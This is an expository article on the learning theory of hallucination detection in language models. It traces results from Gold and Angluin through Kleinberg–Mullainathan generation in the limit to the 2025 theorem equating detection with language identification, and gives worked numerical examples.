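# Impossibility and possibility results for automated hallucination detection

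## What hallucination detection means and how the question is made formal

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. Some of that text is fluent and plausible but false, and researchers call such output a hallucination. Nobody can check by hand everything that a widely used model produces, so engineers build programs to do it, which is called automated hallucination detection. The theoretical question is whether a program can determine if a language model produces falsehoods, given an endless supply of true statements and free access to the model.

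Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues formulated hallucination detection as a mathematical problem in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a preprint from April 2025 that was published at that year's Conference on Language Modeling (COLM). They proved two theorems. The first shows that a program given only true statements can detect hallucinations if and only if a learner could identify the whole set of truths from those same statements. For most families of candidate truths, no learner can do this. The second shows that a program also given false statements, labelled as false, can detect hallucinations for every countable family of candidates.

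Karbasi and colleagues take the contrast as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. How strongly it supports RLHF depends on what "detect" and "can" mean in the theorems, where both words have meanings somewhat different from their everyday ones.

### The pieces of the game

The set-up is based on a model of language learning that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Dana Angluin developed it in 1980, and Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan adapted it to text generation in 2024. The word "language" comes from this earlier work and here means only a set of statements.

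The *domain* X is the set of all statements that anyone could make, true or false. It is countable, because any statement a person can write down is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so its members can be listed as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The *target language* K is the subset of X containing the true statements, and any statement outside K counts as a hallucination. There is no third category for opinions, vague claims or statements that used to be true.

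The detector is given a *collection*, a countable list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. One of them is K, but the detector isn't told which. Each candidate is a complete hypothesis about which statements are true, and the detector can check whether any given statement belongs to any given candidate. The collection represents what the detector can assume about the world before it receives any data. The richer the collection, the weaker this assumption, and the first theorem is about which collections are too rich for detection.

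The language model is represented by its *output set* G, the set of all statements it can produce. G may be any subset of the domain, whether or not it appears in the collection. The model hallucinates if G is not a subset of K, meaning that it can produce at least one statement outside K. This definition ignores prompts and probabilities, so a statement is either in G or not. The detector can access the model only through *membership queries*, questions of the form "does x belong to G?", each of which gets a correct yes or no. This assumption is generous because a real model that picks its words at random gives some tiny probability to almost any string, so somebody would have to decide how improbable an output must be before it no longer counts as something the model can produce.

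The training data is an *enumeration* of K, an infinite stream w₁, w₂, w₃, … of true statements (*positive examples*) in which every member of K appears at least once. Statements can repeat and appear in any order. The stream is usually pictured as coming from an adversary who secretly picks K from the collection and then arranges the stream to make the task as hard as the rules allow. The adversary can delay a particular truth for any finite number of steps, but must eventually include it.

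Play goes in steps. At step t the detector receives w_t, puts finitely many queries to G, and outputs a guess d_t, which is 1 for "no hallucination" and 0 for "hallucination". It succeeds if there is some step t* after which every guess is right:

$$d_t = 1 \text{ if } G \subseteq K, \quad d_t = 0 \text{ if } G \not\subseteq K, \qquad \text{for all } t > t^*.$$

A collection allows detection if a *single* detector succeeds for every target K in the collection, every output set G and every enumeration of K. If K and G were fixed before the detector was chosen, the task would be trivial, because either "always output 1" or "always output 0" would be correct from the first step. The step t* may differ from case to case, and the definition sets no limit on t*, the number of wrong guesses before it, or the computing time between guesses.

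### What "in the limit" allows

A detector that is correct from some finite step onward is correct *in the limit*. As a simple example with numbers in place of statements, let the domain be the natural numbers and let the candidates be the initial segments {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} and so on, so that the truths are the numbers up to some unknown n. Suppose a detector has checked, by each step t, which of the numbers 1 to t belong to G. It outputs 1 if every member of G found so far has already appeared in the stream of truths, and 0 otherwise.

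Here is a run of this detector with K = {1,2,3,4,5,6} and G = {2,4,6}, a model that does not hallucinate.

| Step | Number shown as true | Members of G found so far | Found but not yet shown | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | none | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2, 4 | none | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 2, 4, 6 | none | 1 |
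| 8 | 5 | 2, 4, 6 | none | 1 |

The guess is wrong at steps 4 and 6 and right from step 7 onward. But nothing at step 7 shows that the guess won't change again. Given the detector's data so far, G might still contain 9 or 5,000, and a later query would reveal that. The definition of success does not require the detector to announce that it has finished, and in general it never has grounds to do so. A user who reads the guess at step 7 gets the right answer, but with no assurance that it is right.

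This detector succeeds for the whole collection of initial segments. If G contains some number x outside K, the detector finds x at step x. Since x never appears in the stream, the guess is 0 from then on. If G lies inside K, then G is finite because K is. After finitely many steps, the detector has found every element of G and all of them have appeared in the stream, so the guess stays at 1.

### The running example

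Now suppose the collection contains one more candidate, the set N of all natural numbers, in addition to every initial segment {1,...,n}. Suppose also that the model can output every number, so G = N. The model never hallucinates if K is N, but if K is {1,...,n} for some n, every output greater than n is a hallucination.

The numbers can stand for real statements. For example, the number k can stand for "there are at least k pairs of twin primes", where twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. If there are infinitely many pairs, all these statements are true and K = N. If there are exactly n pairs, only the first n statements are true. A model with G = N affirms the statement for every k.

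If the detector has received a million examples, the numbers 1 to 1,000,000 in order, they could come from N, from {1,...,1,000,000}, in which case the rest of the stream will consist of repetitions, or from {1,...,n} for any larger n. The right guess is 1 in the first case and 0 in all the others, so the detector can't tell from these examples which guess is right. More queries to the model don't help, since the reply is yes for every number and the detector learns only that G looks like N. A billion examples would leave the same ambiguity.

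This does not yet prove that detection in the limit is impossible, because in the earlier run the detector succeeded even though the evidence was never conclusive. Adding N to the collection allows G to be both infinite and wholly true, and the rule from the table fails in exactly that case. Let G = K = N, and let the stream run 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. By step t the detector has found all the numbers up to t in G, but only about half of them have appeared in the stream. From step 2 onward, the detector has always found some number in G that has not yet appeared in the stream, so it keeps guessing 0 when the correct guess is 1. The same rule would have been right throughout if the stream had run 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which is why success has to hold for every order. The opposite policy, "output 1 always", is right for K = N and wrong for every initial segment. Defeating every possible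 rule takes an argument that goes back to Gold, in which the adversary arranges the stream in response to the learner's guesses.

### Labelled false statements

A statement that has not yet appeared in an enumeration may be false, or it may appear later. The second theorem concerns a *labelled enumeration*, which removes this ambiguity. Every statement in the domain, true or false, appears at some finite step, with a label of 1 if it belongs to K and 0 if it does not. The statements labelled 0 are the *negative examples*. The rest of the game, including the condition for success, is unchanged.

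Gold called the unlabelled stream a text and the labelled one an informant. The names are still in use, for example in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). In the running example with K = {1,...,1,000,000}, a text never contains 1,000,001, whereas an informant must eventually contain it with the label 0.

The labels depend on the domain, not on the model. A negative example is a false statement labeled as false, whether or not the model under test could produce it, and the stream eventually includes every false statement with its label. Human feedback on a model's answers covers far fewer statements and is more selective.

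### Judging a model and judging an answer

Most engineering work on hallucination detection instead judges individual responses or parts of them. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) treat detection as a statistical hypothesis test on a model's responses. They take a hallucination to be a response that sounds confident but is incorrect or nonsensical. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues observe that most earlier work gives a yes-or-no verdict, while many applications require identifying which parts of a text lack support.

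The guess in the formal game applies to G, the set of everything the model could ever output. The correct guess is 0 if G contains any false statement, whether only one is false or nearly all are, and it does not identify which statements are false. If the model can produce only one sentence and that sentence is true, the correct guess is 1.

The engineering task of judging a single statement x differs greatly from the general formal task, as the case G = {x} shows. A detector that outputs 0 until x appears in the stream, and 1 from then on, succeeds for every collection from positive examples alone. If x is true, it appears at some finite step, and the output is correct from then on. If x is false, it never appears, and the output 0 is correct at every step. The rule from the table extends this result to any model with finitely many possible outputs, again for every collection and without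 negative examples. The impossibility in the first theorem therefore comes from models with infinitely many outputs, not from the difficulty of telling a true statement from a false one. For such a model, the verdict "no hallucination" is a claim about every output, but at any finite step the stream has confirmed only finitely many of them.

The single-answer task is still not easy in practice. The detector just described looks statements up in a growing list of known truths. It labels a true statement a hallucination until that statement appears on the list, and the adversary can delay this for an arbitrarily long time. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer about a drug dosage needs a verdict now, on a statement the detector has probably never seen, and will accept a known error rate to get one. Success in the limit includes no deadline or error rate, so a possibility theorem in this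 framework guarantees much less than a working detector, and an impossibility theorem does not rule one out for individual answers.

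## 1967 to 2024: learning a language from correct examples alone

In Gold's 1967 game, which involves no language model, a learner receives an enumeration of the target language K and names one candidate from the collection after every example. The learner *identifies* K in the limit if, from some finite step onward, every candidate it names equals K. As with detection, a collection is identifiable if a single learner succeeds for every target and every enumeration.

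*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) traces part of Gold's motivation to the question of how children learn to speak.

### Gold's two theorems

Gold proved that no learner can identify a collection from enumerations if it contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. The proof also works for the smaller collection in the running example, which consists of N and all the initial segments {1,...,n}.

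Against any learner, the adversary starts by repeating the number 1 until the learner names {1}. A successful learner must eventually do so, because an endless stream of 1s is an enumeration of {1}. The adversary then repeats 2 until the learner names {1,2}, which a successful learner must also do because the stream could now be an enumeration of {1,2}. The adversary then moves on to 3, and so on. If the learner never names {1,...,n} at some stage n, the stream stays at that stage forever and the learner fails on {1,...,n}. If the learner names every segment in turn, every number appears in the stream, which makes it an enumeration of N, and the learner has named a wrong language infinitely often.

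The learner is a fixed rule, so the adversary can work out all of its guesses before play begins. The adversary can therefore commit to K and the whole stream in advance, as the rules require.

The same argument proves the general theorem if the members of the infinite language are listed as a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and the finite languages are {a₁}, {a₁, a₂} and so on. Adding other candidates to the collection cannot make the task easier, because the learner has to succeed on every candidate.

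By Gold's second theorem, a learner can identify *every* countable collection from a labelled enumeration. At each step, the learner names the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Let L_z be the first candidate equal to K. Each earlier candidate L_j differs from K on at least one statement, and that statement appears at some finite step with a label that contradicts L_j. There are only finitely many earlier candidates, so after finitely many steps the labels have ruled them all out. No label ever contradicts L_z, so the learner names it from then on.

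Here is the rule at work on the list N, {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3}, ... when K = {1,2,3}.

| Step | Statement | Label | First candidate that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | N |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | {1,2} |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | {1,2} |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | {1,2,3} |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | {1,2,3} |

At step 4 the guess is already right, although {1,2,3,4} still fits the data. The label on 5 rules out N. An unlabelled stream could never rule out N, because every correct example belongs to N, so the same rule would answer N forever. Moving N further down the list doesn't help, because its position must be finite and infinitely many initial segments come after it.

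Gold reports in his abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, that the context-sensitive languages are learnable from an informant, but not even the regular languages are learnable from a text. Regular languages, which a machine with a fixed finite memory can recognise, are a small part of the context-sensitive ones. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) credit Gold with the general statement for countable collections.

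Many cognitive scientists read the first theorem as a result about children. Johnson (2004) sets out the argument. If a child gets no negative information, some other mechanism must keep her from settling on too expressive a language, and that mechanism is most plausibly specific to language, unlearned and therefore innate. Gold's proof supports only the first part of this argument. It shows that a learner given only positive examples needs a restricted collection of languages to start from, but it doesn't show where the restriction comes from. It also assumes an adversary who fully controls what the child hears.

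### Tell-tale sets

Some infinite collections can nevertheless be identified from positive examples, and in 1980 Angluin characterized exactly which ones. If a learner names a language that contains all of K and more, every later example will be consistent with the mistake. The learner therefore needs a way to tell when a large candidate is safe to name.

A *tell-tale set* for a candidate L_i is a finite set T such that

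$$T \subseteq L_i \quad\text{and no } L_j \text{ in the collection satisfies } T \subseteq L_j \subsetneq L_i .$$

Once all of T has appeared in the stream, K cannot be a candidate that is a proper subset of L_i. Angluin proved that, for learners without computational limits, a collection is identifiable from positive examples if and only if every language in it has a tell-tale set.

If the tell-tale sets T₁, T₂, ... exist, the learner can search the first t candidates at step t and name the first L_i that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale set T_i has appeared in full. Let L_z again be the first candidate equal to K. Its tell-tale set is finite and lies in K, so it appears in full after finitely many steps, and L_z qualifies from then on. An earlier candidate L_j that does not contain K is ruled out once a member of K outside L_j appears in the stream. An earlier candidate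 L_j that does contain K must be strictly larger than K. By the definition of a tell-tale set, K then cannot contain all of T_j, so T_j never appears in full and L_j never qualifies.

The converse uses an observation that Lange and colleagues attribute to Blum and Blum. Suppose a learner identifies the collection, and let L be one of the candidates. Then some finite sequence of members of L locks the learner in, meaning that the learner names L after this sequence and keeps naming it whatever further members of L it sees. Otherwise, an adversary could always extend a finite sequence of members of L to make the learner guess wrong. By adding the next unseen member of L after each wrong guess, the adversary would enumerate all of L while making the learner err infinitely often.

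The statements in the locking sequence form a tell-tale set. If some candidate L′ that is a proper subset of L contained them all, the adversary could present the locking sequence and then enumerate L′. Every example would belong to L, so the learner would keep naming L even though the target was L′.

In the running example, the segment {1,...,n} has the tell-tale set {n}, because no shorter segment contains n. N has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of numbers with largest member m also lies inside {1,...,m}, which is a proper subset of N. The collection is therefore unidentifiable, even though every other candidate has a tell-tale set.

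The collection of multiples, where L_i = {i, 2i, 3i, ...} for each i ≥ 1, also contains N, as L₁. If L_j is a proper subset of L_i, then j is a multiple of i greater than i, so L_j does not contain i. So {i} is a tell-tale set for L_i, and in particular {1} is one for N. N can therefore be identified among the multiples but not among the initial segments, because whether a language has a tell-tale set depends on the other languages in the collection.

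An even simpler learner for the multiples guesses L_g, where g is the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. Suppose K is the set of multiples of 6 and the stream begins 60, 24, 18. Then g is 60, then 12, then 6, so the learner finds the target before 6 itself appears. In general, g can't fall below 6, because 6 divides every example, and it reaches 6 at the latest when 6 appears.

The multiples have *finite thickness*, Angluin's term for the property that each statement belongs to only finitely many candidates. The number 60, for instance, belongs to L_i only when i divides 60. Finite thickness guarantees that every candidate L has a tell-tale set. Any x in L belongs to only finitely many candidates that are proper subsets of L, and each of these lacks some member of L. One missing member from each, together with x, forms a tell-tale set for L. Finite thickness is not necessary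 for identification. The initial segments without N don't have it, because the number 1 belongs to all of them, but they are still identifiable.

Small changes to a collection of languages can determine whether it is identifiable from positive examples. Lange and colleagues describe a collection that Angluin studied, in which each language comes from a pattern built out of letters, concatenation and repetition. The collection has finite thickness and is identifiable if "repeat" means one or more times, but no learner can identify it from positive examples if "repeat" means zero or more times and the alphabet has at least two letters.

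### What a program can do with tell-tale sets

The learner above compares the data with T_i, so it needs access to T_i. A learner without computational limits can be any function from finite streams to guesses, so the sets only need to exist. For a computer program, whether their existence is enough depends on a detail in the definition of success.

Gold required the learner to settle on one index and repeat it forever. Under that requirement, a program can identify a collection only if a second program can list the members of a tell-tale set for each candidate. The second program doesn't have to indicate when a list is complete. No program can identify certain collections, even though every candidate in them has a tell-tale set. A looser definition accepts any correct index at each step, so a learner may alternate between two places on the list where K occurs. Lange and colleagues report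 that under this definition a program can identify any collection that has tell-tale sets, even if no program can list their members.

Their survey also contains an example of a listing that nobody can know to be complete. For each computer program k, the statements are the pairs (k,0), (k,1), (k,2) and so on, and one candidate contains all of them. If program k halts after h steps when given its own number as input, the collection also contains the finite sets {(k,0),...,(k,m)} for every m from 1 to h. The infinite candidate has a tell-tale set in either case. If program k never halts, {(k,0)} is enough. If it halts after h steps, the set needs a pair beyond (k,h). A lister can write down (k,0), run program k, and add (k,h+1) if it ever halts.

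A program can therefore identify this collection, but only if it sometimes retracts guesses that the data have not contradicted. Suppose a learner changes its guess only when an example rules the guess out. To succeed, it must never guess a candidate larger than the target, because no correct example would rule that guess out. Now suppose it sees (k,0), (k,1) and so on. At some step, after seeing the pairs up to (k,m), it must guess a candidate that contains pairs it has not seen. If program k were going to halt at step m or later, the pairs shown so far would form a candidate, and the guess would be too large. So program k has either halted already or will never halt, and running it for m steps determines which. No program can decide this for every k, so no such learner exists. For some identifiable collections, then, a learning program cannot avoid guesses that count false statements as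 true.

### Random examples

Gold's adversary can delay a correct example for arbitrarily long, whereas real text arrives in something closer to a random order. Angluin studied randomly drawn examples in a 1988 report. The adversary chooses K and a probability distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the members of K, and the examples are drawn independently from that distribution. Every member of K then eventually appears with probability 1, so whatever was identifiable in Gold's model remains identifiable. Whether randomness makes anything else identifiable depends on what the learner knows about the distribution.

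Suppose the learner knows the distribution that goes with each candidate. In the running example, let the draws be uniform when K = {1,...,n}, and let the number k have probability 2^{-k} when K = N. The share of 1s in the stream then tends to 1/n for the segment {1,...,n} and to 1/2 for N. This separates N from every segment except {1,2}, which a single 3 in the stream rules out. The learner can therefore identify this collection with probability 1, although no learner can identify it under Gold's rules.

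The same approach works for any countable list of distributions P₁, P₂, ... . After t draws, the learner names the language of the first P_i whose probability for each of the first t statements in the domain is within t^{-1/4} of that statement's observed frequency. The chance that the true distribution fails this test at step t is at most 2t·exp(−2√t). These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the true distribution fails only finitely often. A wrong distribution differs from the true one on some statement by a fixed amount, so as the tolerance shrinks, it eventually fails every test. James Horning's 1969 thesis on grammatical inference takes this general approach. His learner chooses among probabilistic grammars, each of which fixes the probability of every sentence it generates, so the learner can use observed frequencies as evidence.

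This is a strong assumption when applied to truths about the world. For every hypothesis about which statements are true, the learner would have to know how often people would say each statement.

If the distribution can be anything, the earlier impossibility result holds again. The running example shows roughly why. Suppose a learner succeeds with probability 1 on every initial segment, and an adversary choosing the distribution gives almost all the probability to the number 1. As long as only 1s appear, the learner must eventually name {1}, and the adversary can make larger numbers so improbable that none is likely to appear before then. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to 2, so the learner very probably names {1,2} before it sees a 3. Continuing this way gives every number some probability, which makes N the target. The adversary can make the total probability of a larger number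 appearing too early as low as it likes, so with high probability the learner names wrong segments infinitely often.

Angluin's theorem applies to every collection of languages that is not identifiable in Gold's sense. As Kalavasis and colleagues report it, for any learner there is some target and distribution on which the learner fails, with probability at least 1/3, to settle on a correct index. They strengthen this by showing that, with probability at least 1/3, the learner guesses wrong infinitely often, so even learners allowed to alternate between correct indices fail. They also show that if a collection is identifiable, some learner's probability of error falls almost exponentially in the number of examples, whereas if it is not, no learner's probability of error falls to zero, however slowly.

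*Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states that the same collections of languages are identifiable from random examples as from adversarial ones, and that Angluin's 1980 condition characterises them. It also finds that the two settings differ under differential privacy, which requires that changing a single example barely affect the learner's output. A private learner facing an adversary cannot identify the correct language even from two infinite candidates when one contains the other, but Angluin's condition is again sufficient when the examples are random.

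### Producing new truths without naming the language

For decades these results suggested that little was possible from positive examples without strong assumptions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's game but changed what the learner has to output. The learner now produces one statement at each step, and it *generates* from K in the limit if, from some finite step onward, every statement it produces belongs to K and has not yet appeared in the stream. Every candidate language must be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new statements in K. They proved that a single algorithm generates in the limit for every countable collection of infinite languages.

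Part of their example shows how much easier generating a language is than identifying it. Let the candidates be the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set R_i = {i, i+1, i+2, ...}. No learner can identify this collection. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2, ... until the learner names R₀, then adds −1 and continues upward until the learner names R₋₁, and so on downward. The stream ends up containing every integer, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. But a generator can simply output the largest number so far plus one, which belongs to every candidate that fits the data, including K.

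A statement that belongs to every candidate that fits the examples is always a safe output, but every such statement may have already appeared. In an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, each candidate is an arithmetic progression a, a+b, a+2b, ... plus an arbitrary finite set of extra integers. Any finite sample might consist entirely of extras, so no unseen number belongs to every candidate that fits. A generator can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers seen so far, i < j, and outputting j + (j − i). Once the examples include two members of the progression larger than every extra, the two largest examples both come from the progression and the output is correct.

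The general proof depends on the order of the list. A candidate is *critical* at step t if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every candidate earlier in the list that also contains them. The proof has three steps.

1. K becomes critical at some finite step and stays critical. Let L_z be K. Each earlier candidate that does not contain K lacks some member of K, and once that member appears, the candidate no longer fits. After finitely many steps all the earlier candidates that still fit contain K, which is what makes L_z critical.
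2. Critical candidates are nested. If L_i and L_j are both critical and i < j, then L_j lies inside L_i, directly from the definition.
3. At step t the generator looks at the first t candidates, takes the last critical one, and outputs its first unseen member. Once K is critical and t is at least z, the last critical candidate is either K or something after K on the list. In both cases it lies inside K, so the output is true.

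Suppose the collection is L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, where Lᵢ is the set of multiples of i. Let K be the set of multiples of 6, and let the stream begin 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 6. At step 1 the generator considers only L₁ and outputs 1. From step 2 to step 5 the last critical candidate is L₂, the even numbers, and the generator outputs 2. L₃ also fits the data, but it is not critical because it does not lie inside L₂. None of these five outputs is in K. At step 6 the generator also considers L₆, which fits the data and lies inside L₁, L₂ and L₃, so it outputs 42, and every later output is also a multiple of 6.

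This construction is not yet a program, because it requires checking whether one infinite set lies inside another, which can't be done by testing members one at a time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make it a program by comparing candidates only on the first m statements of the domain and letting m grow as the game continues.

For finite collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a stronger result. After a fixed number of distinct examples, which depends only on the collection, the algorithm can generate endless new elements of the target language. Identification has no such guarantee. Suppose the candidates are N and the even numbers. A learner can identify the target in the limit by answering "even" until an odd number appears, but no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct answer, because when the target is N the adversary can show even numbers for as long as it likes.

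The generator never identifies K, and in later steps it may work from candidates much smaller than K. Detecting hallucinations is harder than generation. Karbasi and colleagues showed in 2025 that detection is as hard as identification.

### Covering the language without error

For the collection of sets R_i, the generator that adds one to the largest number so far makes no errors. But if the stream begins with 0, it never produces a negative number, so it covers only half the language when K contains all the integers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan saw the same tension in their general algorithm, which at first draws on candidates that are too large and outputs falsehoods, and later shrinks its range to stay within K. They compared the later phase to *mode collapse*, the tendency of some generative models to produce only a few kinds of output, and asked whether the trade-off is unavoidable.

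Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most collections of languages, no generator can have both consistency and breadth. They treat the generator as a trained model with a set of possible outputs, and they draw its training set S at random from the target language K. The generator is *consistent* if the probability that its outputs all lie in K and outside S tends to 1 as S grows. It has *breadth* if the probability that its outputs include every member of K outside S tends to 1. Together, the two requirements mean that the set of possible outputs eventually matches the unseen part of K exactly. No generator can meet both if the collection is not identifiable, provided that a program can decide from the generator's description whether it can produce a given string.

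The proviso holds for any system that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each. A program can determine whether such a system can produce a given string by checking that each token in the string has a positive probability after the ones before it. Today's language models fit this description, including those that call other software while writing.

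The proof is easiest to follow when the examples come from an enumeration instead of random draws. Suppose a generator is consistent and has breadth. From some step onward, its possible outputs together with the examples so far make up exactly K. A learner can then test whether any statement x is true by checking whether x has appeared or the generator can produce it. A "no" is now as reliable as a "yes", so the generator provides the missing negative examples. At step t the learner tests the first t statements of the domain in this way and names the first candidate that agrees with all the answers, which is Gold's rule for labelled data. This identifies K, so the collection is identifiable. The version with random examples takes more work because it uses the dichotomy about speed to rule out that a collection that cannot be identified when an adversary chooses the examples becomes identifiable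 at some slow rate from random draws.

The proviso about deciding membership turned out to be unnecessary. Charikar and Pabbaraju, in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), constructed a collection on which no generator of any kind can achieve breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), then proved the general statement that some generator eventually produces exactly the unseen part of K if and only if the collection is identifiable. Their proof relies on the fact that a set of outputs that covers K exactly cannot also cover a different language exactly. Any property that is exclusive in this way is achievable only for collections in which every language has a tell-tale set.

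A weaker requirement, *approximate* breadth, lets the generator miss finitely many elements of the target language K but still allows no errors. Some unidentifiable collections can meet it. An example is the collection containing N and every set N∖{k}, which lacks only the number k. N has no tell-tale set here, since any finite set of numbers lies inside N∖{k} for some larger k. Suppose the generator outputs all unseen numbers except the smallest. If K is N∖{k}, the smallest unseen number is eventually always k, so the output is exactly the unseen part of K. If K is N, the generator makes no errors and misses one number at each step.

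This relaxation helps only to a limited extent, however. Kalavasis and colleagues show that approximate breadth requires a weakened form of Angluin's condition, which even the regular languages fail to meet. In the example just given, the generator's set of outputs never stops changing when K is N, because the truth it omits keeps changing. If the set of outputs must also stop changing at some finite step, approximate breadth is possible only for identifiable collections, just like exact breadth. A 2025 result by Kleinberg and Wei is more encouraging. They let the generator miss infinitely many truths and measure the fraction of K it covers. Their algorithm eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial fraction.

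The obstacle disappears if the learner also sees false statements labelled as false. Given a labelled enumeration, a learner can use Gold's rule to find K in any countable collection, and a generator can then produce every unseen member of K and nothing else. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that with random labelled examples, the probability of failure falls exponentially in the number of examples. They interpreted this as support for training on human feedback, and Karbasi and colleagues later made a similar argument for detection.

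## April 2025: detecting hallucinations is as hard as identifying the language

Karbasi and colleagues proved that, from positive examples alone, hallucinations can be detected in the limit for a countable collection of languages if and only if a learner can identify the target language in the limit. This holds even though a detector only answers yes or no about one model, while a learner must pick the target out of an infinite list. By Angluin's theorem, both tasks are possible exactly when every candidate language has a tell-tale set, a finite subset that no candidate strictly inside that language contains.

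The proof shows how to turn any successful learner into a detector, and any successful detector into a learner. Both conversions treat the original algorithm as a black box, only feeding it inputs and reading its outputs.

### From a learner to a detector

Suppose some learner identifies the collection, and fix a listing x₁, x₂, x₃, ... of the domain. At step t, the detector does the following.

1. It passes the new example to the learner and takes the learner's current guess, a candidate L.
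2. It checks, for each of the statements x₁, ..., x_t, whether the statement belongs to G and whether it belongs to L.
3. It outputs 0 if one of these statements belongs to G but not to L, and 1 otherwise.

Let s be the step from which the learner's guesses are right. If G is a subset of K, the detector finds no statement in G that lies outside K, so it outputs 1 at every step from s onward. If G is not a subset of K, let x_m be the first statement in the listing that belongs to G but not to K. From the later of steps s and m onward, the learner's guess is K and the detector checks x_m, so it outputs 0.

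The collection of multiples shows both kinds of temporary error. The earlier learner names L_g, the multiples of g, where g is the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. Let K again be the multiples of 6 and the stream begin 60, 24, 18, so that g is 60, then 12, then 6. Suppose the model can output every multiple of 6 and also 8. The learner is right from step 3, but the detector doesn't check 8 until step 8, so it wrongly outputs 1 through step 7 and correctly outputs 0 from step 8 on.

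Now suppose the model can output only the multiples of 6, and the stream repeats 60 ten times before it reaches 24 and 18. At step 6 the detector finds 6 in G. Since 6 is not a multiple of 60, it wrongly outputs 0. It keeps outputting 0 through step 11, when g is 12, and outputs 1 from step 12 onward.

The learner inside this detector identifies which statements are true without querying the model, so the same learner would work for every model. At step t, the detector queries the model t times and compares the model's outputs with the statements the learner identified as true.

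### From a detector to a learner

The opposite conversion works because a successful detector must work for every subset G of the domain, and each candidate language is itself a subset of the domain. The learner can therefore run the detector on a candidate L_i as if L_i were the output set of some model. When the detector queries whether a statement x belongs to G, the learner answers by checking whether x belongs to L_i. In the limit, the detector outputs 1 if L_i is a subset of K and 0 if it isn't.

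The learner can test the opposite inclusion, K ⊆ L_i, without a detector. If L_i lacks some member of K, the examples eventually rule it out, and otherwise they never do. L_i equals K when both inclusions hold.

| Relation of L_i to K | Does L_i contain every example? | Detector's eventual output on L_i |
|---|---|---|
| L_i equals K | Yes | 1 |
| L_i is strictly larger than K | Yes | 0 |
| L_i is strictly smaller than K | No | 1 |
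| Neither contains the other | No | 0 |

If a candidate contains all of K and more, the examples can't rule it out, because every true statement belongs to it. The detector can, because a model that could produce everything in that candidate would produce some falsehoods. If a candidate contains only part of K, the detector won't rule it out, because a model that can produce only some of the truths doesn't hallucinate, but the examples will as soon as they include a truth the candidate lacks.

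At step t, the learner considers the first t candidates and keeps those that contain all the examples so far. It runs a separate copy of the detector on each of these and names the first one on which the detector outputs 1. If there is none, it names L₁ as a placeholder.

To see that this works, let L_z be the first candidate equal to K. Only z − 1 candidates come before it, and each differs from K.

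- If an earlier candidate lacks some member of K, the learner discards it when that member appears.
- If an earlier candidate contains all of K, it is strictly larger than K, so the detector outputs 0 on it from some finite step onward.
- The learner considers L_z from step z and never discards it, and the detector outputs 1 on it from some finite step onward.

These are finitely many steps, so one of them is the latest, and from that step onward the learner names L_z.

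The learner must choose the *first* candidate that passes. Infinitely many candidates come after L_z, and there may be no step by which the detector is right about all of them. At every step, some later candidate might pass wrongly, but this doesn't change the learner's choice, because it stops at L_z first.

Karbasi and colleagues note that comparing the candidates with the examples requires only 2t − 1 new membership checks at step t. The learner compares the new example with the t − 1 candidates it was already considering, and the new candidate L_t with all t examples. Running the detector takes more computation, because each new candidate needs a fresh copy of the detector that must process the whole stream so far.

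Suppose the algorithm runs on the multiples, K is the set of multiples of 4, and the stream begins 8, 12, 4, 16. The algorithm uses the detector from the first conversion, which at step t outputs 0 on a candidate if some number from 1 to t belongs to that candidate but is not a multiple of g.

| Step | Example | g | Candidates that contain all examples | Detector outputs 0 on | Learner names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
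| 1 | 8 | 8 | L₁ | L₁ | L₁ (placeholder) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | L₁, L₂ | L₁, L₂ | L₁ (placeholder) |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | L₁, L₂ | L₁, L₂ | L₁ (placeholder) |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | L₁, L₂, L₄ | L₁, L₂ | L₄ |

The learner first considers L₃ at step 3 and rules it out because 8 is not a multiple of 3. At step 4, L₁, L₂ and L₄ all contain every example so far. The detector outputs 0 on L₁ because 1 is not a multiple of g, and 0 on L₂ because 2 is not a multiple of g. It outputs 1 on L₄ because the only number it checks there is 4, which is a multiple of g. The learner names L₄ from this step on.

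The learner's answer could have been wrong for much longer. If the stream had begun with a long run of multiples of 8, such as 8, 16, 24, 32, then g would have stayed at 8 and the detector would have output 0 on L₄. From step 8, the learner would have given the wrong answer L₈ until a number such as 4 or 12 appeared.

In this example the detector already computes g, which gives the target directly, so the conversion is unnecessary. But the learner uses only the detector's outputs, so the same conversion would work with a detector that never computed a guess about K. This is why the theorem holds whatever method a detector uses. If the detector succeeds for a collection, the collection is identifiable.

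### A direct proof for the running example

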